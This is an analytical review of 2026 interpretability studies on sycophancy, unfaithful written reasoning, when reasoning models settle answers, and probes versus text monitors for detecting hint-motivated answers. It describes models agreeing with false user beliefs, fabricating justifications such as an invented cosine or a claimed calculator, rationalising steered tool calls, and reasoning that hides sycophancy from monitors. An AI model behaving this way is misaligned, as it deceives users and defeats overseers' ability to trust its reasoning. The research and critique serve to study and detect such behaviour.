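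According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), reading the logits of the answer letters assumes that the model, when writing freely, would answer with a letter and choose the one that ranks first. Models that reason in writing may reach a different answer, which these single-letter experiments cannot capture.

Probes can sometimes detect information that the logit lens misses. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct answer's letter from activations in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with the physician's wrong hint. On questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. They describe this as erasure of the correct answer.

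The high accuracy before layer 28 is better evidence for an override than the Decision Scores are, because it suggests that Gemma's activations still favoured the correct answer after the model had read the hint. The fall to 5% is weaker evidence for erasure. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so the probes may have learned to detect the upcoming answer. If so, they would score far below the 25% expected by chance whenever the hint changed the answer, even if the correct answer was still encoded elsewhere.

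The order of the prompt also matters, because these models compute each token's activations from only that token and the ones before it. When the hint follows the question, as in Joswin and colleagues' experiment, the activations for the question and its options are the same as they would be without the hint. Anything the model computed at those tokens is still there, so erasure can only have happened at later positions. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the opinion came first and could influence how the model processed the question from the start. An override is therefore more plausible in Joswin and colleagues' experiment than in Wang and colleagues'.

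Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models generally agree with a user's false belief even though some of their attention heads register the error. In one task, models assessed true and false statements presented without a user's opinion. In another, a user stated a correct or an incorrect belief. Pandey ranked the attention heads in each task by how much their output differed between the correct and incorrect versions. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69% to 70%).

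Chen and colleagues object that heads found this way probably reflect whether a statement is true, not what the user's opinion is. This counts against using these heads to locate the opinion, but it hardly weakens Pandey's argument, which needs a signal about truth.

A more serious problem is that Pandey's comparison averages over all prompts with a false belief, whether or not the model agreed with it. Before the intervention, Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of the false beliefs, so most of the average may come from cases where the model resisted and nothing overrode the signal. The silencing experiment shows that these heads help the model resist false beliefs. Showing that the model "registers" the error and agrees anyway would require finding the signal specifically in the responses where it agreed.

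### Different kinds of sycophancy

Giving way to "Are you sure?" and adopting a user's stated opinion are both sycophantic, but the internal process can differ. When Chen and colleagues replaced the user's preferred answer with a general expression of doubt, only four of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pressure encoded the model's original, correct answer. The team infers that these heads suppress that answer, since the user has not suggested another. If so, "overridden" fits this case better, because the model has already stated the correct answer and its activations still encode it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also used probes to look for the components involved when models abandon correct answers, then intervened on them to test their effect.

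Sycophancy can also be divided by whether the question has a correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy, in which a model withdraws a correction after the user objects, with opinion sycophancy, in which it abandons a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The researchers trained probes to recognise one kind and tested them on both. The results are AUC values, which give the chance that a probe scores a random sycophantic response above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

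| Model | Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy worked well on the other in Gemma but much less well in Llama. Steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, gave a similar result. In Llama, a vector derived from opinion sycophancy changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by 19. In Gemma, the two vectors worked about equally well on either kind.

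The probes may have relied partly on wording, because Baez and colleagues took activations from the end of the response, after the model had written its agreement or disagreement. A simple classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual responses and 0.91 on its opinion responses, almost as high as the probes' scores. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the probe results that factual and opinion agreement share a representation in Gemma. Pandey found a division more like Llama's in five models. Agreement on contested opinions used many of the same heads as agreement with false facts but produced output in a nearly unrelated direction.

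Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to play different characters. Three agreed, either out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The other two conditions were a neutral baseline and an anti-sycophantic control. Probes could tell the characters apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards. A language model judge that saw only the text identified the right character in 57.8% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

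The neutral character's activations and written responses most often resembled those of different characters. At layer 18, its activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding character's in 84.7% of situations. Its written responses were closest to the approval-seeking character's in 54.2% and to the conflict-avoiding character's in 20.8%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes these situations in a conflict-avoidant way but responds in a socially engaged way, so tests of its output and changes to its activations may target different kinds of sycophancy.

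This mismatch is less striking than it sounds, because the comparison assigned every neutral response to one of the three sycophantic characters, even if it did not closely resemble any of them. The judge gave the neutral responses an average sycophancy score of 0.35, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the three characters. The activations also reflect the instructions, and the neutral instructions may have been closest to the conflict-avoiding ones.

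As a check, the team wrote 80 scenarios without character instructions, and newly trained probes still distinguished the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each kind had its own type of scenario, such as a hostile colleague for conflict avoidance or a possible promotion for approval-seeking. The probes could have recognised the situation instead of a motive, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the text may explain the separation. The logit lens again missed information, showing almost no difference between the kinds until about layer 23, although they were easiest to separate at layer 18.

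### Working backwards from the user's answer

All of these experiments examine the answer or the activations around it. A user's suggestion can also determine the steps a model writes before its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. In its written reasoning, it gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to reach 4.

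The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced one another and the next token. The graph showed that the model had divided the user's suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and had written the result, 0.8, as though it were the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, the response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one.

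They compared this with a problem that Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64 and getting 8, whatever answer the user suggested. In a third case, Haiku had to find the cosine with no suggestion from the user. It claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers caution that their method captures only part of the computation.

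The trace is direct evidence that the model's explanation was unfaithful, because it shows where the 0.8 that the model presented as a calculated value came from. It is not evidence that the user's answer overrode the model's judgment, because the model apparently had no value of its own for the cosine.

The researchers chose these few prompts largely knowing what they would find, so the cases don't show how common such backwards reasoning is. Their method also could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because it does not trace what causes attention heads to select particular tokens. Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues studied that step directly, but in smaller models that answered without written reasoning.

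## When the answer is settled during written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Only the reasoning it writes before settling on an answer can have led to that answer, so if it settles in the first few sentences, most of the written reasoning did not contribute to the choice.

### Three ways to date a decision

In forced answering, researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and record the model's answer. Lanham and colleagues used this method to test whether reasoning affected the answer. Repeating it after every sentence gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. The last change in the series marks when the model settled on its answer.

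In answer decoding, researchers train a probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to a given point, without interrupting the model. In resampling, they let the model continue from that point many times and count how often each final answer comes up.

These methods can disagree. Suppose a model has written three sentences about which planet has the shortest day. Its forced answer, which is what it would say if stopped there, is Jupiter, and a probe also predicts Jupiter from its activations. But when the model continues 20 times from the third sentence, it ends with Jupiter 12 times and Saturn 8 times, so only resampling shows that the answer is not yet settled.

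Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3, answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The answers often flipped for a sentence or two and then flipped back, so the team also counted lasting changes separately. By this measure, Qwen3-4B never changed its first answer on 67% of multiple-choice questions and 99% of tasks that involved choosing a software tool, but on only 24% of maths problems. Averaged over all tasks, the answer changed in 32% of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The title therefore describes tool choice much better than maths. The last change can be identified only in hindsight, since an answer that stayed the same for the rest of one run might have changed in another.

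### Early answers on easy questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers, probes and a text monitor on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The text monitor was a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning up to a given point and either named the answer the model being tested had committed to or reported that the text did not yet show one. The probes were attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance.

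On a corrected version of MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of an answer that its text does not reveal. They measured this by comparing how steeply accuracy rose for the monitor and for either the probes or forced answers. A value near 0 means the monitor improved at about the same pace as the other method.

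| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's results differ sharply between easy and hard questions. GPT-OSS's results differ less, but its values on GPQA Diamond are still about half of those on MMLU.

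Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The monitor could identify an answer only once the text indicated one, while the probe could guess from the start. Most explanations give reasons before a conclusion, so a gap shows that the text has not yet indicated the answer, but not that it misdescribes the computation. Some individual cases are stronger evidence of misdescription. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

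Boppana and colleagues also examined backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. These would be only for show if the model's internal confidence stayed high while it wrote them. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 0.020 such moments per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. They write in the abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but a twofold difference is much weaker than that phrase implies.

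Within a response, the timing of these written moments relative to belief shifts was also inconsistent. The team counted a belief shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps. In R1's responses, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written moments tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window, so they don't show whether the text follows the internal change or helps cause it.

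If the answer is settled early, stopping the reasoning there should reduce accuracy only slightly. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its MMLU performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of performance and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's headline figures differ, with token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond.

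These savings don't prove that the later reasoning was useless, because checking a correct answer leaves it unchanged. In another of R1's responses, to a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fits Python 2, so stopping there would have kept the mistake. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

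### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied responses in which reasoning clearly helped, excluding those where the model was already correct without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. They then made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in the probability of the leading answer, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is that probability after sentence i.

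In GPT-OSS-20B, confidence usually jumped at one sentence instead of growing steadily, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the jump, the model sometimes favoured another answer for a time. Responses where this happened were more than twice as long as the others, which suggests that the reasoning before the jump helped determine the answer.

The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43 to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than task difficulty. These results don't directly contradict Boppana and colleagues, because the selection removed the easy questions that a model can answer at once.

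To test what the text after the boundary contributes, the team changed some numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. In one condition, they changed numbers only after the boundary and kept the full text. In the other, they changed numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes after the boundary | Answer kept, changes up to the boundary |
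|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. In the first condition, the model could still read the intact reasoning that led to the answer, while in the second it had no later text to help it recover.

Reasoning written after the boundary can still change the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so they overstate the case in calling this reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They also acknowledge that the forcing phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have continued to deliberate. The boundary therefore marks when the model would give its final answer if interrupted.

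### Decisions before any reasoning

The choice of whether to use a tool may form even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests along with descriptions of software tools. A linear probe on the activations before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

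The early prediction could mean that the model has already decided, but the probe may instead be picking up on features of the request. If no available tool fits, the model will probably not call one, so a probe that detects the poor fit will predict the outcome. The early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning in just over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may sometimes change the choice.

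To test whether activations influenced the decision to call a tool, the team computed the average difference between activations that preceded a call and activations that did not. They added this vector to encourage a call or subtracted it to discourage one. This steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions according to the abstract, and between 11% and 79% at the strongest settings with reasoning turned on. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false distinction flipped no decisions.

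The vector therefore affects the choice specifically, but the experiment provides little evidence about when the model chooses. The team derived the vector from activations before the reasoning, then applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so it could have influenced every sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest steering flipped 26 to 62% of decisions with reasoning and 18 to 29% without it, which is consistent with an influence that builds up as the model writes.

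The written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it reasoned that the volume tool might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100.

Two language model judges classified the responses. When steering caused a tool call and the judges agreed, 156 of 161 responses rationalised the call by inventing support for it or dismissing a reason against it. When steering prevented a call, only 4 of 88 invented support, while 61 hesitated at length or wavered between the options.

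### Why a decodable answer is not yet a decision

More generally, a probe for the final answer may detect only the option the model is about to mention. Suppose a model is about to write "It could be Saturn, but Jupiter spins faster." Just before the word "Saturn", its activations must contain the information needed to write that word. A probe could detect this and output Saturn, even if the model has not chosen it. If the next option mentioned happens to be the final answer, the same signal will look like an early decision.

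Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the signal for the next option a model would name from the signal for its final answer. They trained a probe to predict each one, using activations from the same positions. They analyzed correct responses to an artificial puzzle in which neither an option's wording nor its role gives away the answer. They chose positions just before the model first named a wrong option, and only if it had not yet named the correct one, so the two targets always differed.

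| Model | Next option named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Han and colleagues subtract chance from each probe accuracy, then take the difference between the two results. This difference is (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6), or about 70 points, for Qwen3.5-4B and 57.5 points for Llama. The probes detected the option about to appear in the text but almost no sign of the final answer.

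The timing in Qwen3.5-4B supports the same conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe identified it 18% of the time, about chance. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Testing the probe only at the peak would make it seem that the model had reached a firm decision.

A weak probe could also miss a final answer that was there. To check, the team added the correct option's representation to the activations at reduced strength. At a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B rose to 31.7%, so it could detect a fairly faint signal of that kind. It might still miss an answer that the model stores in another form.

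In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activations before one option's name with those from before another's. The next option the model named changed to match in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. This suggests that changing what a model is about to write can leave its conclusion unchanged, although the researchers had not set a threshold in advance for calling the effect on the answer negligible.

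Han and colleagues also found a clear counterexample to their main result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, an attention probe over all the preceding text predicted the final answer much better than the next option. At one layer, its accuracy was 62.8 points above baseline for the final answer and 23.0 for the next option. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, accuracy for the final answer was already 40.2 points above baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's conclusion and not simply the truth.

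The two experiments differed in the task, the model, the positions and the type of probe. The team tried to separate these factors, but some probes did not train properly, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

The critique weakens the inference that a model has decided on an answer once a probe can read it. It applies most to readings taken while the model is weighing options by name. For example, Boppana and colleagues found belief shifts around backtracking, but a probe's reading might change because the model is about to mention another option. Nobody has tested whether this explains those shifts. The critique also applies to experiments such as those of Joswin and colleagues, where the final answer is the next token.

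The evidence for early decodability on MMLU is stronger. Forced answers showed the same pattern without a probe, and in Qwen3-8B the final answer can be decoded before any option appears in the text. The tool-call result is also hard to explain by the next token, since hundreds of tokens of reasoning usually come before the call. But even in these cases, the decoded answer may only be the model's leading answer at that point. The commitment boundary is measured with forced answers, so it avoids the problem with probes but has the same limitation.

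### How agreement with a user develops

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used resampling to find where reasoning turns towards a user's wrong answer. It tested four small reasoning models on school science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Each question came at the end of a five-turn conversation in which the user expressed uncertainty or described a personal stake, then suggested a wrong answer.

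For each sentence k, the model completed its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is

Imp(k) = (share correct from before k) − (share correct from after k)

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct when the model continues from before a sentence, and 4 of 20 when it continues from after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events typical of plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer, and the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from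 +5.4 to −2.4.

Detailed results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B cover 101 responses that agreed with the user and 408 that stayed correct. At the 0.5 threshold, 87% of the agreeing responses contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5 to 15% of the way through the reasoning.

Duszenko describes an anchor as a sentence that commits the model to agreement, but the counts do not fit that description well. The share of correct continuations can fall by 50 percentage points at most twice before it has to recover, so 509 responses could contain at most 1,018 anchors without a recovery. Duszenko reports 1,462, which means that in some responses the likely outcome must have shifted towards agreeing with the user and then back again.

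Duszenko also trained probes at the end of the prompt and at the anchor.

| Model | End of prompt | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Chance is 50%. Duszenko concludes from the rise that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because "user" appears ten times as often in anchors as in sentences that commit the model to the correct answer. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a classifier using activations clearly beat one using only the text (91.9% against 76.7%, with a looser definition of an anchor), but in Falcon the text classifier did better. The resampling is therefore stronger evidence than the probes that agreement develops as the model writes.

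### How reasoning reduces and masks sycophancy

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared six models with and without written reasoning on 3,096 questions with correct answers and 3,076 questions of judgment, such as everyday moral dilemmas. The prompt included a wrong or opposing answer attributed to either the user or a Stanford professor. The table shows how often models adopted that answer on factual questions they had originally answered correctly.

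| Model | User, no reasoning | User, reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

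Reasoning increased agreement in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reduced it in every other model. Across all the models and both kinds of question, reasoning removed agreement in 8,467 cases and introduced it in 3,176. In another 10,692, the model agreed with or without reasoning.

When models agreed less often, they did not always return to their original answers. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 chose a third option in 31 to 37% of cases, compared with 4 to 5% without it. The original answers came from prompts without reasoning, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the user or the professor.

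Feng and colleagues followed the change inside three open-weight models by cutting the reasoning into ten parts and forcing an answer after each. They read the layers with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer's format. At each point they subtracted the logit of the suggested answer from that of the original one. This difference rose when reasoning removed agreement with the suggestion and fell when reasoning introduced it. When the model agreed both with and without reasoning, its preference for the suggested answer grew stronger.

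The team takes these curves as evidence that sycophancy develops during reasoning. But they had sorted the responses by the model's answers without and with reasoning, which largely determines where each curve starts and ends. The curves add information about the path between those points, but an average over many responses can look gradual even if each response changes suddenly, at a different time. The counts are simpler evidence, because reasoning would not have changed so many answers if the prompt had already settled them.

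Reasoning can also make the remaining sycophancy harder to see. The length, vocabulary, grammar and sentiment of the text differed little between prompts with and without a suggested answer. On questions of judgment, sycophantic responses mostly argued only one side. In one example, a novelist felt guilty because they enjoyed writing torture scenes that were crucial to the story, and the user thought the novelist should stop. Qwen2.5 listed concerns about the scenes and agreed, without seriously weighing what the story would lose. A reader could easily mistake this response for the model's independent view.

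"Masking" describes the factual questions less well. In the most common pattern, the reasoning supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one, which a careful reader could notice. Calculation errors and invented facts were rarer but harder to spot. When reasoning removed the model's agreement with the suggestion, the text most often ignored the suggestion, so it did not record that resistance either.

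### Predictable does not mean fixed

Probes can partly predict agreement before reasoning begins, even if it develops during reasoning. Duszenko's probes were right 55 to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, and Mirtaheri and Belkin also predicted motivated responses better than chance before any reasoning. Duszenko goes too far in treating the low accuracy as ruling out a bias already present in the prompt's activations. Three of the four models were well above 50%, and a probe can miss information that the activations contain.

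A prompt can make agreement likely without making it certain. Let q be the probability that the model agrees on a given prompt, averaged over all the ways its reasoning might go. The outcome is fixed in advance only if q is 0 or 1. Someone who knew q would predict the more likely outcome and be right with probability max(q, 1 − q). If q is 0.7 for half of the prompts and 0.3 for the other half, the best possible predictions are right 70% of the time, even though no outcome is fixed in advance.

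If predictions are right 95% of the time, the less likely outcome has an average chance of at most 5%. Tool choice may often be nearly this settled before the reasoning starts, since Datta and colleagues found that it almost never changed during reasoning. Agreement with a user is less settled. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave in to the user, 87% of its responses contained a strong anchor, which requires at least half of the continuations on one side of the sentence to be correct. Each of those responses therefore had a point from which the model would have answered correctly at least half of the time.

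## Detecting rationalised answers from activations and from text

Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones without asking the question again. They compared a probe on the model's activations with a monitor that read the model's written reasoning.

### The experiment

The questions came from MMLU, AQuA (algebra word problems), CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge (school science). Each dataset supplied 3,200 questions for training and 800 for testing, except ARC-Challenge, which supplied 800 and 200. No question appeared in both training and testing. Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B answered the questions with a hint towards each option in turn, and the paired-prompt test supplied the label for each hinted response.

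Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted cases in which the text did not reveal the hint, so for the expert and metadata hints they dropped every response whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". These keywords caught nearly all the mentions of the hint that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, found in a sample. The researchers did not filter responses to the prior-answer hint, so some of those may openly refer to the earlier answer.

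They recorded the residual stream at up to 16 layers, just before the first token of reasoning and again at the last. They trained probes for three tasks:

- Hint recovery: identify the option that the hint named.
- Detection after the reasoning: decide whether a response that gives the hinted answer is motivated or aligned.
- Detection before the reasoning: predict whether the response will be motivated, as opposed to aligned or resistant.

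Once the model has answered, we can identify responses that resisted the hint without a detector, because their answers differ from the hinted one. Before the model starts reasoning, there is no answer to check, so the probe must also predict whether the model will resist the hint.

GPT-5-nano also served as the text monitor. It received the hinted prompt, the full reasoning, the final answer and a description of how the hint worked. It scored from 0 to 1 how likely the model was to have answered differently without the hint.

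### The Recursive Feature Machine

Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a more flexible probe than a linear one. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the RFM, which alternates between fitting a predictor and finding which directions in the activations matter to the prediction.

The predictor relies on similarity. It compares two activation vectors x and x′ with a function called a kernel:

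K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

The kernel equals 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number L controls how quickly it falls, and the matrix M controls how much each direction counts towards the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so all directions count equally at first.

To score a new vector x, the probe adds up its similarities to the N training vectors, each with its own weight:

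f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + α_N K(x_N, x)

The weights come from kernel ridge regression, α = (G + λI)⁻¹y, where G contains the similarities between all pairs of training vectors, y contains the labels (1 for motivated, 0 otherwise), and λ limits how closely the probe can fit noise.

The probe then updates M from the gradients of f:

M_new = (1/N) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) gives the direction in which the score rises fastest at xᵢ, so directions that affect the score more receive larger values in the new matrix. Mirtaheri and Belkin then refitted the probe with the new distances. They ran ten rounds and used validation questions to choose among 18 combinations of settings.

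A simple case shows why this can beat a linear probe. Suppose a question has two options. Let u be +1 if the hint names the first option and −1 if it names the second, and let v be +1 if the model itself prefers the first and −1 if it prefers the second. The hint conflicts with the preference when uv = −1. On a graph of u against v, the two conflicting cases are at opposite corners of a square, so a linear probe on u and v fails because no straight line separates them from the two agreeing cases.

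A kernel predictor can learn the rule f = uv because it scores each corner from nearby examples. The gradient of uv is v in the u direction, u in the v direction and zero in every other direction. The new matrix, averaged over the four corners, has a 1 for u, a 1 for v and zeros everywhere else. The next round therefore ignores the thousands of irrelevant directions in the activations.

This is the case for which *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends the RFM, where a label depends on only a few directions but in a way that a linear model can't capture. The first fit need not be very accurate. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that when a function depends on a few directions, the gradients can identify them even if the first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the function.

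In Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests, the RFM usually matched or beat a linear probe, most clearly on activations from before the reasoning. On activations from after the reasoning, the RFM did better for Qwen and Gemma, but the linear probe did better for Llama.

### What the probes detected

At the end of the reasoning, probes recovered the hinted option less accurately in Llama than in Qwen and Gemma, though still well above chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked probe accuracy throughout the reasoning in one case, Qwen on MMLU questions with the expert hint. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They infer that the model re-engages with the hint as it nears its answer.

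Each probe read the activations at a single token, while the hint stayed in the prompt, where attention heads could retrieve it at any time. The low point therefore does not show that the model had lost the hint. The later rise could partly reflect the answer the model was about to give, which is the hinted option whenever the model follows the hint. But the probes also recovered the hint accurately at the end when the model gave a different answer, so this can't be the full explanation.

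Probes applied before the model generated its reasoning predicted motivated responses with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 across the models, question sets and hints. Accuracy improved in later layers. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest using such probes to flag a response early, so that the model need not generate the reasoning.

They also tested the early probes on the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses. The probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text, even though they had seen no reasoning. This result is less relevant to early flagging because the test left out resistant responses, which nobody can identify until the model has answered. The range of 0.65 to 0.82 is the better guide to how an early warning would perform.

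When applied after the reasoning, the probes beat the monitor for all three models, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The probe succeeded, for example, on the school science question in which a metadata tag moved Qwen's answer from A to B. It gave the response a score of 0.954, whereas GPT-5-nano judged that the tag had not motivated the answer. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier workshop version of the study, had also separated the two kinds of response with probes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU.

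### What else could produce these scores

The comparison favoured the probe in two ways. GPT-5-nano is a small model and had only instructions, while the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of hint used in the test. The 3,200 four-option questions yield up to 12,800 hinted prompts for each kind. The keyword filter also removed the responses that are easiest to detect from text. That is reasonable for studying concealed influence, but it means the results don't show which detector would catch more cases in ordinary use.

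A probe could also score well by detecting how hard a question is. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model resists every wrong hint. Each easy question then gives one aligned response and three resistant ones. On the other half, the model follows every hint, so each hard question gives one aligned response and three motivated ones. Now take a probe that detects only whether a question is hard:

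- On the narrower task, every motivated response comes from a hard question, but so do half of the aligned ones. The AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, counting ties as half.
- On the full task, four in five of the responses that are not motivated come from easy questions. The AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

Real questions don't divide this neatly, but the example shows that difficulty alone could produce an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 on the full task.

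The probe may instead detect disagreement between the hint and the model's own preference. Among responses that give the hinted answer, the motivated ones are by definition those where the model answered differently without the hint. A probe for disagreement would therefore be useful for finding answers that depended on the hint, but it would not show how the model reached the answer or wrote its justification. Scoring resistant responses with the same probe would help to test this possibility, because they also involve disagreement. If they scored as high as motivated responses, the probe would not be detecting motivation.

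Detectors can also use correctness as a shortcut. When a model usually answers correctly without a hint, its aligned answers are mostly right and its motivated answers mostly wrong, so a detector can do well by spotting mistakes. A monitor can do the same if it is strong enough to solve the questions itself.

Five controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Random labels: shuffle the labels and refit the probe, to see what score chance and the choice of settings can produce.
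- Unseen hints: train on one type of hint and test on another.
- Matched difficulty: compare motivated and aligned responses to the same question, or to questions the model finds equally hard.
- Stronger monitors: use a more capable model, preferably one that has learned from the same examples as the probe.
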